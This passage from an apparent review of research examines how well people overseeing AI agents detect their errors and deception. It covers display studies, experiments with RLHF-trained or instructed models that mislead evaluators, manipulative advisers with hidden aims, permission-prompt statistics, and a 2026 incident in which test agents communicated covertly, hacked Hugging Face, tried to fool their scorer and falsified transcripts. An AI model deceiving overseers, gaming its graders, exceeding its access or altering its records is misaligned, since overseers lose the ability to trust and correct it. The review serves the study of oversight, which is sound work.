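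Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, video and social media sites, each with one manipulative design. Examples include a pre-ticked box to share the user's data, a confusingly worded question about consent, and an extra item added to the shopping cart. When an agent leaves the box ticked, it serves the website's aim instead of the user's. This study is therefore the closest of the four to misaligned behaviour as defined earlier, although the manipulation is on the page, where an attentive overseer could find it.

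Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on eight other sites. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation. To avoid delays, the researchers showed recordings of the agent at work. Participants could pause the video, let it run to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

The paper says that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were overseeing the agent, but its table shows an improvement in only 10. People did worse in two tasks, and in the other four everyone avoided the manipulation either way. Some of the gains were large. The share of participants who avoided leaving the data-sharing box ticked rose from 33% when working alone to 80% with the agent. Each condition had about 11 people per task, so one person's result changes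 a rate by around nine percentage points.

Much of the success may have been due to Operator rather than the people overseeing it. When Tang and colleagues had earlier run it on all 16 sites without an overseer, it avoided the manipulation on 11 and stopped to ask the user on the other five. People overseeing it avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time on those 11 sites. On the other five, the rates ranged from 25% to 82% and averaged 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone. If the recordings showed the same pauses, the overseers went along with nearly half of the manipulations that Operator had left for them to decide.

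Participants could also avoid a manipulation without detecting it. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and the researchers counted this as avoidance. Every site was manipulative, so an overseer who distrusted everything and always stopped early would have had a perfect score.

Participants said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of tasks as overseers and 59% when working alone. With at most 176 answers in each condition, this gap could be chance. The interviews are more convincing evidence that watching narrowed people's attention. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent picked, and so missed manipulative claims about the other products. Two looked only at the browser tab it had opened. One person said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did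 not even see other ones."

The display made the task harder because it showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they often missed actions because they were switching between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Participants spent effort working out what the agent was doing when they could have been looking at the page. Training someone to recognise a pre-ticked box would not help if they never looked at that part of the screen.

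### Displays that help people find errors

A better display might direct an overseer's attention without any training. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested several displays in three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web and runs code. It keeps a trace, which is a running record of the agent's plan, actions and screen contents. The agent's failures were ordinary errors in finding or interpreting information.

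Participants first used the existing trace while the agent ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Some participants saw a warning sign but did not act on it. One realised that the agent was not on the official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

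The researchers then manually created three summaries of finished tasks and asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, whether the agent's answer was correct. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one right one.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
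| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. The flowchart put the most emphasis on the agent's steps, which drew attention to its approach and away from whether it had carried out each step correctly. The checklist set out what would have to be true for the answer to be right. People using it got the best results but took the longest. However, each display was used with a different set of tasks, so the errors in the checklist's tasks may have been easier to find, and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements out of 23.

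For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants could also search the web. The share of correct judgements was slightly higher with the new display, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271 with the original.

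Participants were faster and more confident with the new display, but they found no more errors. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose only because they wrongly rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. Their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All of these estimates are uncertain because there were so few participants. The time saved on errors could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from zero.

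The checklist is one likely reason for that confidence. It showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's own trace recorded as met. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the trace, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. The new display made the agent's evidence easier to find, but a person who relied on the ticks was still trusting the agent's own report of the result.

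## Experiments on recognising a misleading account from an AI

The green ticks in that display repeated the agent's own record of its work, which was at worst mistaken. An agent's account can also be misleading. Suppose that Priya's agent repairs her backup and reports that it made room by clearing old debugging files. The report could be false, because the files were really the audit log. Priya could discover this by looking at the disk. The report could be selective, because the agent deleted both but mentioned only the debugging files. Priya would then have to check on something that the report gives her no reason to think about. Or the report could be persuasive, because the agent admits to deleting the log but gives a plausible reason, which Priya could reject only if she knew what auditors need.

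Honest errors often leave clues, such as an argument that contradicts itself or a program that crashes, but a misleading account leaves fewer. The overseer then finds failures little more suspicious than harmless actions, so their sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, falls even if they are as careful as before.

Researchers use the word "deceptive" loosely. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, for example, applies it to any false or inaccurate output. In its survey of 220 people about ChatGPT, the most common kinds of deception respondents had met were oversimplified and outdated information, which are ordinary errors. Other researchers have trained models using rewards for convincing answers, or instructed models to argue for something false. None of these experiments used a model that had developed a hidden aim on its own.

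### When training rewards convincing answers

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, build a second model to predict those ratings, and train the first model to get high predicted ratings. Because people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward a model for being convincing as well as for being right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also makes wrong answers harder to catch. They asked people to judge answers that small models, now several generations old, produced before and after the training.

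Thirty-five experienced readers judged answers to questions about long passages and had three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups could therefore check the facts, within limits. Participants knew that answers might be wrong and earned more for correct judgements, but they did not know which version of the model had produced each answer.

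| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward imitating evaluators' judgements | 59% | 35% |
| Passages, reward imitating chatbot users' preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

These hit rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so harder questions do not explain the fall. If anything, the rates overstate detection, because an evaluator who answered "unsure" counted as having rejected the answer. The models became barely more accurate. Wen and colleagues report evaluators' overall error rate rather than their false alarm rate, so d′ cannot be calculated. The overall error rate also rose, from 43% to 58% in the first setting, which is worse than chance.

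The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's output. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training some of them passed every test.

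Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the change in the models. The software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the model that supplied the rewards did not see the passage. Under those conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but has little chance of learning to give correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose above 70% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the experiments with people.

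One version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents.

The critique gives good reason to think that the original experiment overestimated how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. That dispute is separate from how well the evaluators performed. They judged wrong answers from both versions of each model and caught far fewer of the convincing ones, whatever had made those answers convincing.

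### When researchers instruct the AI to mislead

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed each of 1,192 people 20 news headlines or trivia statements. Participants rated how true each statement was, saw feedback from an AI, and could then change their rating. The feedback was wrong about half the time. Some participants saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation. The researchers had prompted an older model, GPT-3, to write explanations for the wrong verdicts as well as the right ones.

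Wrong verdicts were more persuasive with an explanation than without one, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not reliably protect people. Explanations were less convincing when their reasons did not support the verdict, which suggests that people judged the logic to some extent. Participants learned about the deception only afterwards, and the task gave them no source to check the statements against. Their knowledge varied by topic.

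The experiment measured changes in belief on a five-point scale, so it gives no hit rate. One of the paper's examples also labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation was right. This error does not invalidate the main results, but it casts some doubt on the trivia items.

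More recent experiments do allow a comparison of hits and false alarms. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with over 1,000 people. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether an exact scale model of the Earth the size of a billiard ball would be smoother than the ball. In the first two experiments, they got about half right, no better than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered those again. The adviser was usually an AI, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, correct or incorrect.

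Participants were told that the adviser might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically, but not that it might argue for a false answer on purpose. They were not allowed to consult other sources.

If a participant who keeps their own answer counts as flagging the advice, rejecting false advice is a hit and rejecting true advice is a false alarm. The table covers final conversations in two of the experiments, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

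| Adviser and question | False advice rejected | True advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, on a question the participant felt unsure about | 18% | 24% | −0.2 |
| AI, on a question the participant felt sure about | 37% | 22% | 0.4 |
| Another participant, on a question the participant felt sure about | 67% | 35% | 0.8 |

People could not tell false advice from true on questions they were unsure about, and the negative d′ could easily be chance. They did somewhat better on questions they felt sure about, although that experiment used a different AI model. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimate that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about one percentage point over one arguing for a falsehood when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference came from people whose original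 answer was right. So knowing the subject helps, but overseers often rely on an agent's account because they don't know the subject well enough to judge the work directly.

People seemed better at judging advice from another person than from an AI, but the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance. Some human advisers also made the task easier, since they failed to argue for their assigned answer in 9% of their conversations.

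### Learning to distrust the source

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly decided who would see the correct answer after each conversation. This tests feedback better than the coding experiment in which everyone saw their results. For each participant, the adviser was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had given with about 95% confidence.

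| First four conversations | Rejected the false advice, with feedback | Rejected the false advice, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI always wrong | 79% | 52% |
| AI always right | 33% | 62% |

Without feedback, people did not learn from four conversations with an AI that was wrong every time, as the gap between 52% and 62% could be chance. With feedback, they became much warier of the AI that had misled them. But most people who had instead seen the AI proved right four times gave up a correct answer when it then argued for a false one. An agent that did honest work until it had a reason to lie would benefit from the same trust.

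Feedback probably changed people's readiness to believe the source more than their ability to spot a false argument. Jones and colleagues gave other participants only a one-line hint that named an answer without arguing for it. Among those who received feedback, 94% rejected the final hint if the earlier ones had been wrong, compared with 75% if they had been right. Distrusting a source after repeated failures is sensible, but it is a change in response criterion, meaning how readily people reject advice. The final advice was always false, so the experiment can't show whether people would have wrongly rejected true advice.

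### Recognising that an AI has a hidden aim

An overseer can reject a false claim without knowing why the AI made it, but the reason affects what to do next. The overseer can correct an honest mistake and carry on, but if the AI meant to mislead, the overseer also has to doubt its other reports.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who had seen the correct answers realised that the consistently wrong adviser was often wrong, but they could not tell why. On a seven-point scale, they rated accidental error at 5.7 as an explanation and the true explanation, a deliberate instruction to mislead, at 5.9. They had little evidence, because they saw only the adviser's side of the argument and whether it was correct.

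*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a chatbot manipulating them during everyday tasks. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that was scripted to manipulate them, for example by favouring a brand or agreeing with them too readily. Participants could flag this behaviour, but 80% never did. Human coders did not always find the intended manipulation in the conversations, so some of what participants seemed to miss may not have been there.

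In that experiment, a separate monitoring program warned one group whenever it detected manipulation. This group followed 53.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the group without help, but did not flag significantly more of them. People can evidently act on a warning without being able to identify the manipulation themselves. Briefing people about manipulative behaviour beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations.

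Excessive agreement was especially hard to notice. Participants flagged it only 4% of the time and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with it. Interviews in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) suggest that people miss it because they expect an assistant to be nice and to agree with them. Most interviewees quickly saw through exaggerated praise of their personal qualities, but several found it natural when an assistant endorsed a risky decision to stop taking medication.

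Whether people recognise manipulation depends heavily on how obvious it is, which experimenters control. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) first tried out a manipulative AI adviser on 12 volunteers, who often recognised its intent unaided. One described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The researchers then made the adviser subtler for the main experiment, in which 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used a display that pointed out the adviser's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than those of people without the display.

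This is strong evidence that telling people about a hidden aim protects them from it, but it doesn't show that they could have found the aim themselves. The adviser was manipulative in both groups, so the experiment also can't show how people would react if such a display wrongly labelled an honest AI as manipulative.

### Whether reading the AI's reasoning helps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may be able to read it. The reasoning could reveal an aim that the final answer leaves out, or it could be another persuasive account. Danry et al. and Jones et al. tested explanations and arguments addressed to the reader, so their results bear only indirectly on whether reading a model's reasoning helps an overseer.

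An argument can make a false answer more convincing. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the final advice was always false, people rejected 83% of the one-line hints but only 58% of the advice that came with a conversation. The earlier rounds also included true advice. Among people who received no feedback, those who got hints rejected 68% of the false advice and 75% of the true advice, a d′ of about −0.2. Those who had conversations rejected 52% of the false advice and only 19% of the true advice, a d′ of about 0.9. Hearing the argument made people more willing to accept advice, whether true or false, but it also helped them tell the two apart. Measuring only how often people rejected false advice would have missed this benefit.

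This comparison was exploratory and applies to questions people already felt confident about. In those rounds, each participant received either all true or all false advice, so the comparison is between different people.

How easily the reader can check an explanation matters too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a set of five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If Priya's agent lists the files it deleted and links to a copy of each, she can open one and see that it belongs to the audit log. If the agent writes a page on why the log was redundant, she needs almost as much knowledge to judge the argument as to make the decision herself.

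## Usage records, field studies and incidents

In ordinary use, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows which actions are bad, so the evidence has to come from what users click, what people tell or show researchers about their habits, and how long companies took to notice the failures they eventually found.

### What users approve and what they reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

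The approval rate can't show by itself that users are inattentive, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do. Two users could also each approve 97% of prompts but differ greatly in how well they detect danger. If one refuses 3% of prompts at random without reading them, he catches 3% of the dangerous commands and has a d′ of zero. If the other refuses 90% of the dangerous commands and about 2.9% of the harmless ones, she has a d′ of about 3.2. To tell these users apart, Anthropic would have to know which commands were dangerous, as it did in its experiment with paid testers. The testers' low hit rate is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

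Users may also refuse commands for reasons other than danger. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, at least 29 of every 30 refused commands are harmless. This fits with comments from some programmers on Hacker News, who said they use the prompts to steer the agent.

The figure for plans suggests that users don't accept everything the agent proposes. A plan describes the whole task, which the user probably has a view on how to do, and it arrives before the agent has started, when changes are easy to make. Any of these differences could make people read more closely, but we can't tell from the records which of them matters. Users may also reject a plan because it is incomplete or because they have changed their minds. Unsatisfactory plans are presumably far more common than dangerous commands, so some of the gap between 39% and 3% would remain even if people read both with equal care.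 Anthropic does not say whether the same users produced both figures, and people who work from plans may be more careful to begin with.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking for permission, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of users with such a broad rule could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

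62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Commands that run without these checks never produce a prompt, so they aren't included in the 97%.

A narrow rule can be sensible, since a user who exempts one harmless command has more attention left for the others, but a broad rule approves almost everything in advance. People may write broad rules partly because they are tired of the prompts. Anthropic says that at Gusto, one of its business customers, this fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely. But Anthropic published all these figures to support replacing the prompts with its automated monitor, and they don't separate users who had tired of the prompts from those who had concluded that their projects held nothing worth protecting.

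### How developers say they oversee agents

People who skip the prompts may still check the agent's work in other ways. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers about how they check agents' work. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, lasted about an hour each. All the participants used agents for professional work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do.

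Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted what the developers described into four forms of oversight. The first is setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing commands it may never run. One developer kept such a list up to date, while another had hardly touched the default settings. The second is planning with the agent, including by breaking the work into pieces small enough to check. The third is watching the agent live, and the fourth is reviewing the finished work. The researchers acknowledge that this scheme partly reflects their interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after the agent's run.

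Developers talked most about reviewing finished work. They rarely watched an agent live, and most never deliberately checked its reasoning. Instead, some became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation had gone on for many turns. Noticing a problem midway did not always help. One developer tried to correct an agent, but the correction didn't work, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

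Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers didn't watch agents as they worked because the tasks were small and quick. This reason may not last, as Anthropic now promotes its automated monitor partly as a way to leave agents running for hours. Checking only the end result is riskier when an agent has worked for several hours.

Reviewing everything thoroughly took too long, so developers used shortcuts. One was to assume the agent had followed its plan. A developer who did this read the plan and looked at the result, but did not care what happened in between. This shortcut may partly explain why people scrutinise plans more than commands, since plans are easier to read. But it fails whenever the agent departs from its plan, by mistake or on purpose.

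Another shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. Several developers recognised that this depends on the quality of the tests, some of which the agent wrote. The silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had also passed such tests.

Developers also skimmed. One checked that the agent's changes matched its stated reasons, which can expose a contradiction between the two but not a misunderstanding that affects both. Finally, developers tended to trust the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go.

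Some developers were much stricter when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer's understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the developers' shortcuts were necessary because the systems produce more than anyone can read, and reject the idea that the developers were lazy. If so, a course that tells people to read everything would probably have little effect. Teaching them when each shortcut fails might help more, though nobody in the study tried this. The findings rely on what developers said they did, and the researchers did not count the faults they missed. The developers described ordinary mistakes, such as code that missed unusual cases, rather than agents with hidden aims. They were also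 experienced users at mostly well-funded companies, so people with less knowledge or time may check less.

### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe oversight they observed during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory's staff were testing how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, perform routine research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works' similar conclusions are not fully independent.

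In one task, the researchers had filmed fruit flies while a small light turned on and off, and the agent had to compare the flies' speed with the light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent produced a tidy file whose figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass the automatic check.

The team did not discover that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group until they reviewed how it had reached its answer. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average. With different flies, the same procedure could have given a badly wrong answer. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

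A person found this silent defect by auditing the agent's steps after the run. The auditor needed a record of those steps, time to read it, and enough knowledge of the field to see that one fly can't represent many. Such records are often long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, about as many as a research paper.

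The laboratory did not watch its agents continuously. To monitor a task live, Ryo used a quick check based on how flies walk. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Since the left and right legs alternate, their positions on a graph should rise and fall in opposite directions. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling starts.

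Ryo understood that the check has limits. Some programming languages number list items from 0 and others from 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without errors, the legs alternate and the graph looks plausible. A scientist who knows only this check would accept the result, so even a good rule of thumb should be taught with a warning about what it misses.

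Steering means guiding the agent before it starts, and the team disagreed about how much to specify. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal and the data and left it to choose a method, which made its mistaken assumptions easier to see. A maximal prompt also supplied steps, file formats and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the maximal prompt but cost more to run. The project's supervisor worried that such a prompt might "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability.

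That worry applies to testing, but the instructions also matter for everyday oversight. A scientist who writes down "average each fly first" can check the agent's steps against that instruction. But the scientist has to anticipate the mistake to write it, and an overseer who has to anticipate every mistake may save little time by using an agent. Passi and Singh conclude that organisations should give overseers time, training, expertise and the authority to stop an agent, and that developers should make its work easier to inspect. Their cases illustrate why each of these might be necessary, but Passi and Singh did not measure how much any of them improves detection.

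### How long the Hugging Face incident went unnoticed

Incident reports can show how much time passes between an agent's action and someone noticing it. The most detailed dates come from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Three outside investigators studied the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they had made themselves, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, which makes this a case of misaligned behaviour rather than an honest mistake.

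The table lists the main delays, based on the dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident and those available for Hugging Face.

| What the agents did | When it began | Who noticed, and when | How they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another on an internal service | 12 May | A team at OpenAI, in late May | The team observed an agent doing it |
| Took administrator control of that service | 26 June | OpenAI's responders, on 5 July | They investigated an alert after the service failed |
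| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | AI-assisted monitoring of security records |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | OpenAI, on 20 July | Staff investigated an alert about other activity |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion well before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model sorted the company's security records, separating significant signals from routine activity. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so it noticed them within about two days.

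OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. On 17 July, still unaware of this, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff who followed it up found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the breach.

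OpenAI had missed earlier chances to understand what was happening. On 27 June, the day after the agents took control of the internal service, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next alert, on 5 July, did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July after some security fixes.

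People had therefore noticed the unauthorised communication at least twice before the attack. Training them to spot unusual activity would not have changed the 27 June decision, because the responders had already found the activity. They might have acted differently if they had known that agents communicating without permission was a reason to stop a test. The information also had to reach the people handling the next incident, which depends more on organisation than on individual skill.

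An agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so such tests may set off many harmless alerts. We don't know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had rightly dismissed, so we can't tell whether they were too reluctant to intervene or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

OpenAI says the agents were also highly explicit in their written reasoning about their attempts to deceive the scorer. But the company's monitoring of such reasoning had concentrated on agents doing internal coding work, not on research tests like this one. An overseer who read the reasoning in this case would not have needed any special ability to recognise the deception.

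Those records were difficult to review even afterwards. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

The investigators also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings may refer to different records, but METR did not check OpenAI's account. An overseer who reviews an agent's work may be reading a record that the agent has altered.

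Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. We did not find when those companies noticed the hacks, so these cases can't be added to the comparison of delays.

Even a long list of incidents would not give a hit rate, because that requires the number of failures nobody noticed, and incidents become public only after somebody notices them. The recorded delays before discovery are also biased towards short ones, because failures that remain undiscovered are missing from the list. Hugging Face had its own monitoring and published what it found, which helped OpenAI recognise its agents' part in the attack. When a failure harms nobody outside the company, there may be no outside party to discover what the company missed.

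OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. This lowers the response criterion, which also means more false alarms. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to show that the test was safe to continue.

OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR did not assess that claim, and OpenAI made it after learning what the monitor needed to find.

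## Laboratory studies of why people miss rare failures

Incident reports can show that people missed a failure but rarely why, because nobody controlled what they saw or how often failures occurred. Since the 1940s, psychologists have run experiments that control both, asking participants to spot brief signals on radar-like displays, machine faults in simulated control tasks, or objects hidden in cluttered images. None of the machines had an aim of its own, so the results apply more directly to honest errors than to misaligned behaviour.

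The experiments suggest four reasons why people miss failures. Attention fades during a long watch, people check reliable machines less, they overlook things that rarely appear, and they lose track of work that a machine does for them. Whether training could help depends on what has changed: the person's sensitivity, their response criterion, or how often they look.

### Attention fades during a long watch

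During the Second World War, British radar operators were missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying this problem in 1943. In his clock test, people watched a pointer that moved in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

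*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this decline. Mackworth could reduce or remove it by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break or telling them how they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less sensitive, meaning less able to tell signals from other events. Parasuraman later argued that people grew more reluctant in every kind of task, but that sensitivity fell only when events came in quick succession and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and found that sensitivity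 fell in a much wider range of tasks.

Some of that measured loss may be an artefact of rare false alarms. Suppose an observer judges 200 harmless events in each half of a watch and never raises a false alarm, while her hit rate falls from 90% to 70%. The usual adjustment replaces the zero with half a false alarm, giving a false alarm rate of 0.25%. Her d′ appears to fall from about 4.1 to 3.3. But someone with a constant d′ of 4.2 who had only become more reluctant to report a signal could easily produce the same record, since she would average fewer than one false alarm per half.

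Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to spot the names of four-legged creatures in a stream of words. For one group, they added other creatures, which people were more likely to flag by mistake. The researchers compared responses to these words and to the real targets, and found that people had become more reluctant to flag words but no less sensitive to the targets.

Inattention can also look like a loss of sensitivity. If the overseer from the earlier calculations, who flags 80% of failures and 5% of harmless actions, now looks away half the time, her rates drop to 40% and 2.5%. The formulas give a d′ of 1.7 instead of 2.5 and a criterion of 1.1 instead of 0.4, so she seems less able to recognise failures and more reluctant to flag them, although nothing has changed when she is looking. Klein and Feltmate describe one large data set in which researchers first found evidence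 of lost sensitivity, then found evidence of lapses in attention instead when they used a method that could distinguish the two. They still think it would be wrong to rule out a real loss of sensitivity in every task.

A break may help an overseer whose attention is drifting, but training in how to recognise failures probably won't. Anthropic published no false alarm rates, so the fall in refusals among its testers could reflect any of these changes.

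### People check reliable machines less

Overseers may also pay less attention to a machine because it seems reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people watch an automated system for failures while they did other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than those with varying reliability. The researchers called this complacency.

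When watching the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied. They could evidently recognise the failures, so when they had other tasks too, they probably missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. If so, their skill and willingness to flag failures had not changed, but a d′ calculated from all the failures would still fall because it would include those they never saw. More practice at recognising failures would not prevent misses of this kind.

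A programmer who answers email while an agent works is in a similar position to the participants who had several tasks. But an agent's faults are often harder to recognise, so people who only have to monitor an agent may not do as well as the participants who only had to monitor. The participants who checked a coding agent's code had nothing else to do, and they still fixed only 39% of the silent defects.

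Making a machine less reliable does not solve the problem either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who did the task by hand. Complacency is also more than mind wandering. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds did not wander more when the automation was more reliable, though its experiment had only 16 participants and could have missed a modest difference.

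### Rare targets are easier to miss

Even an overseer who looks at every item tends to miss more failures when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much more quickly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

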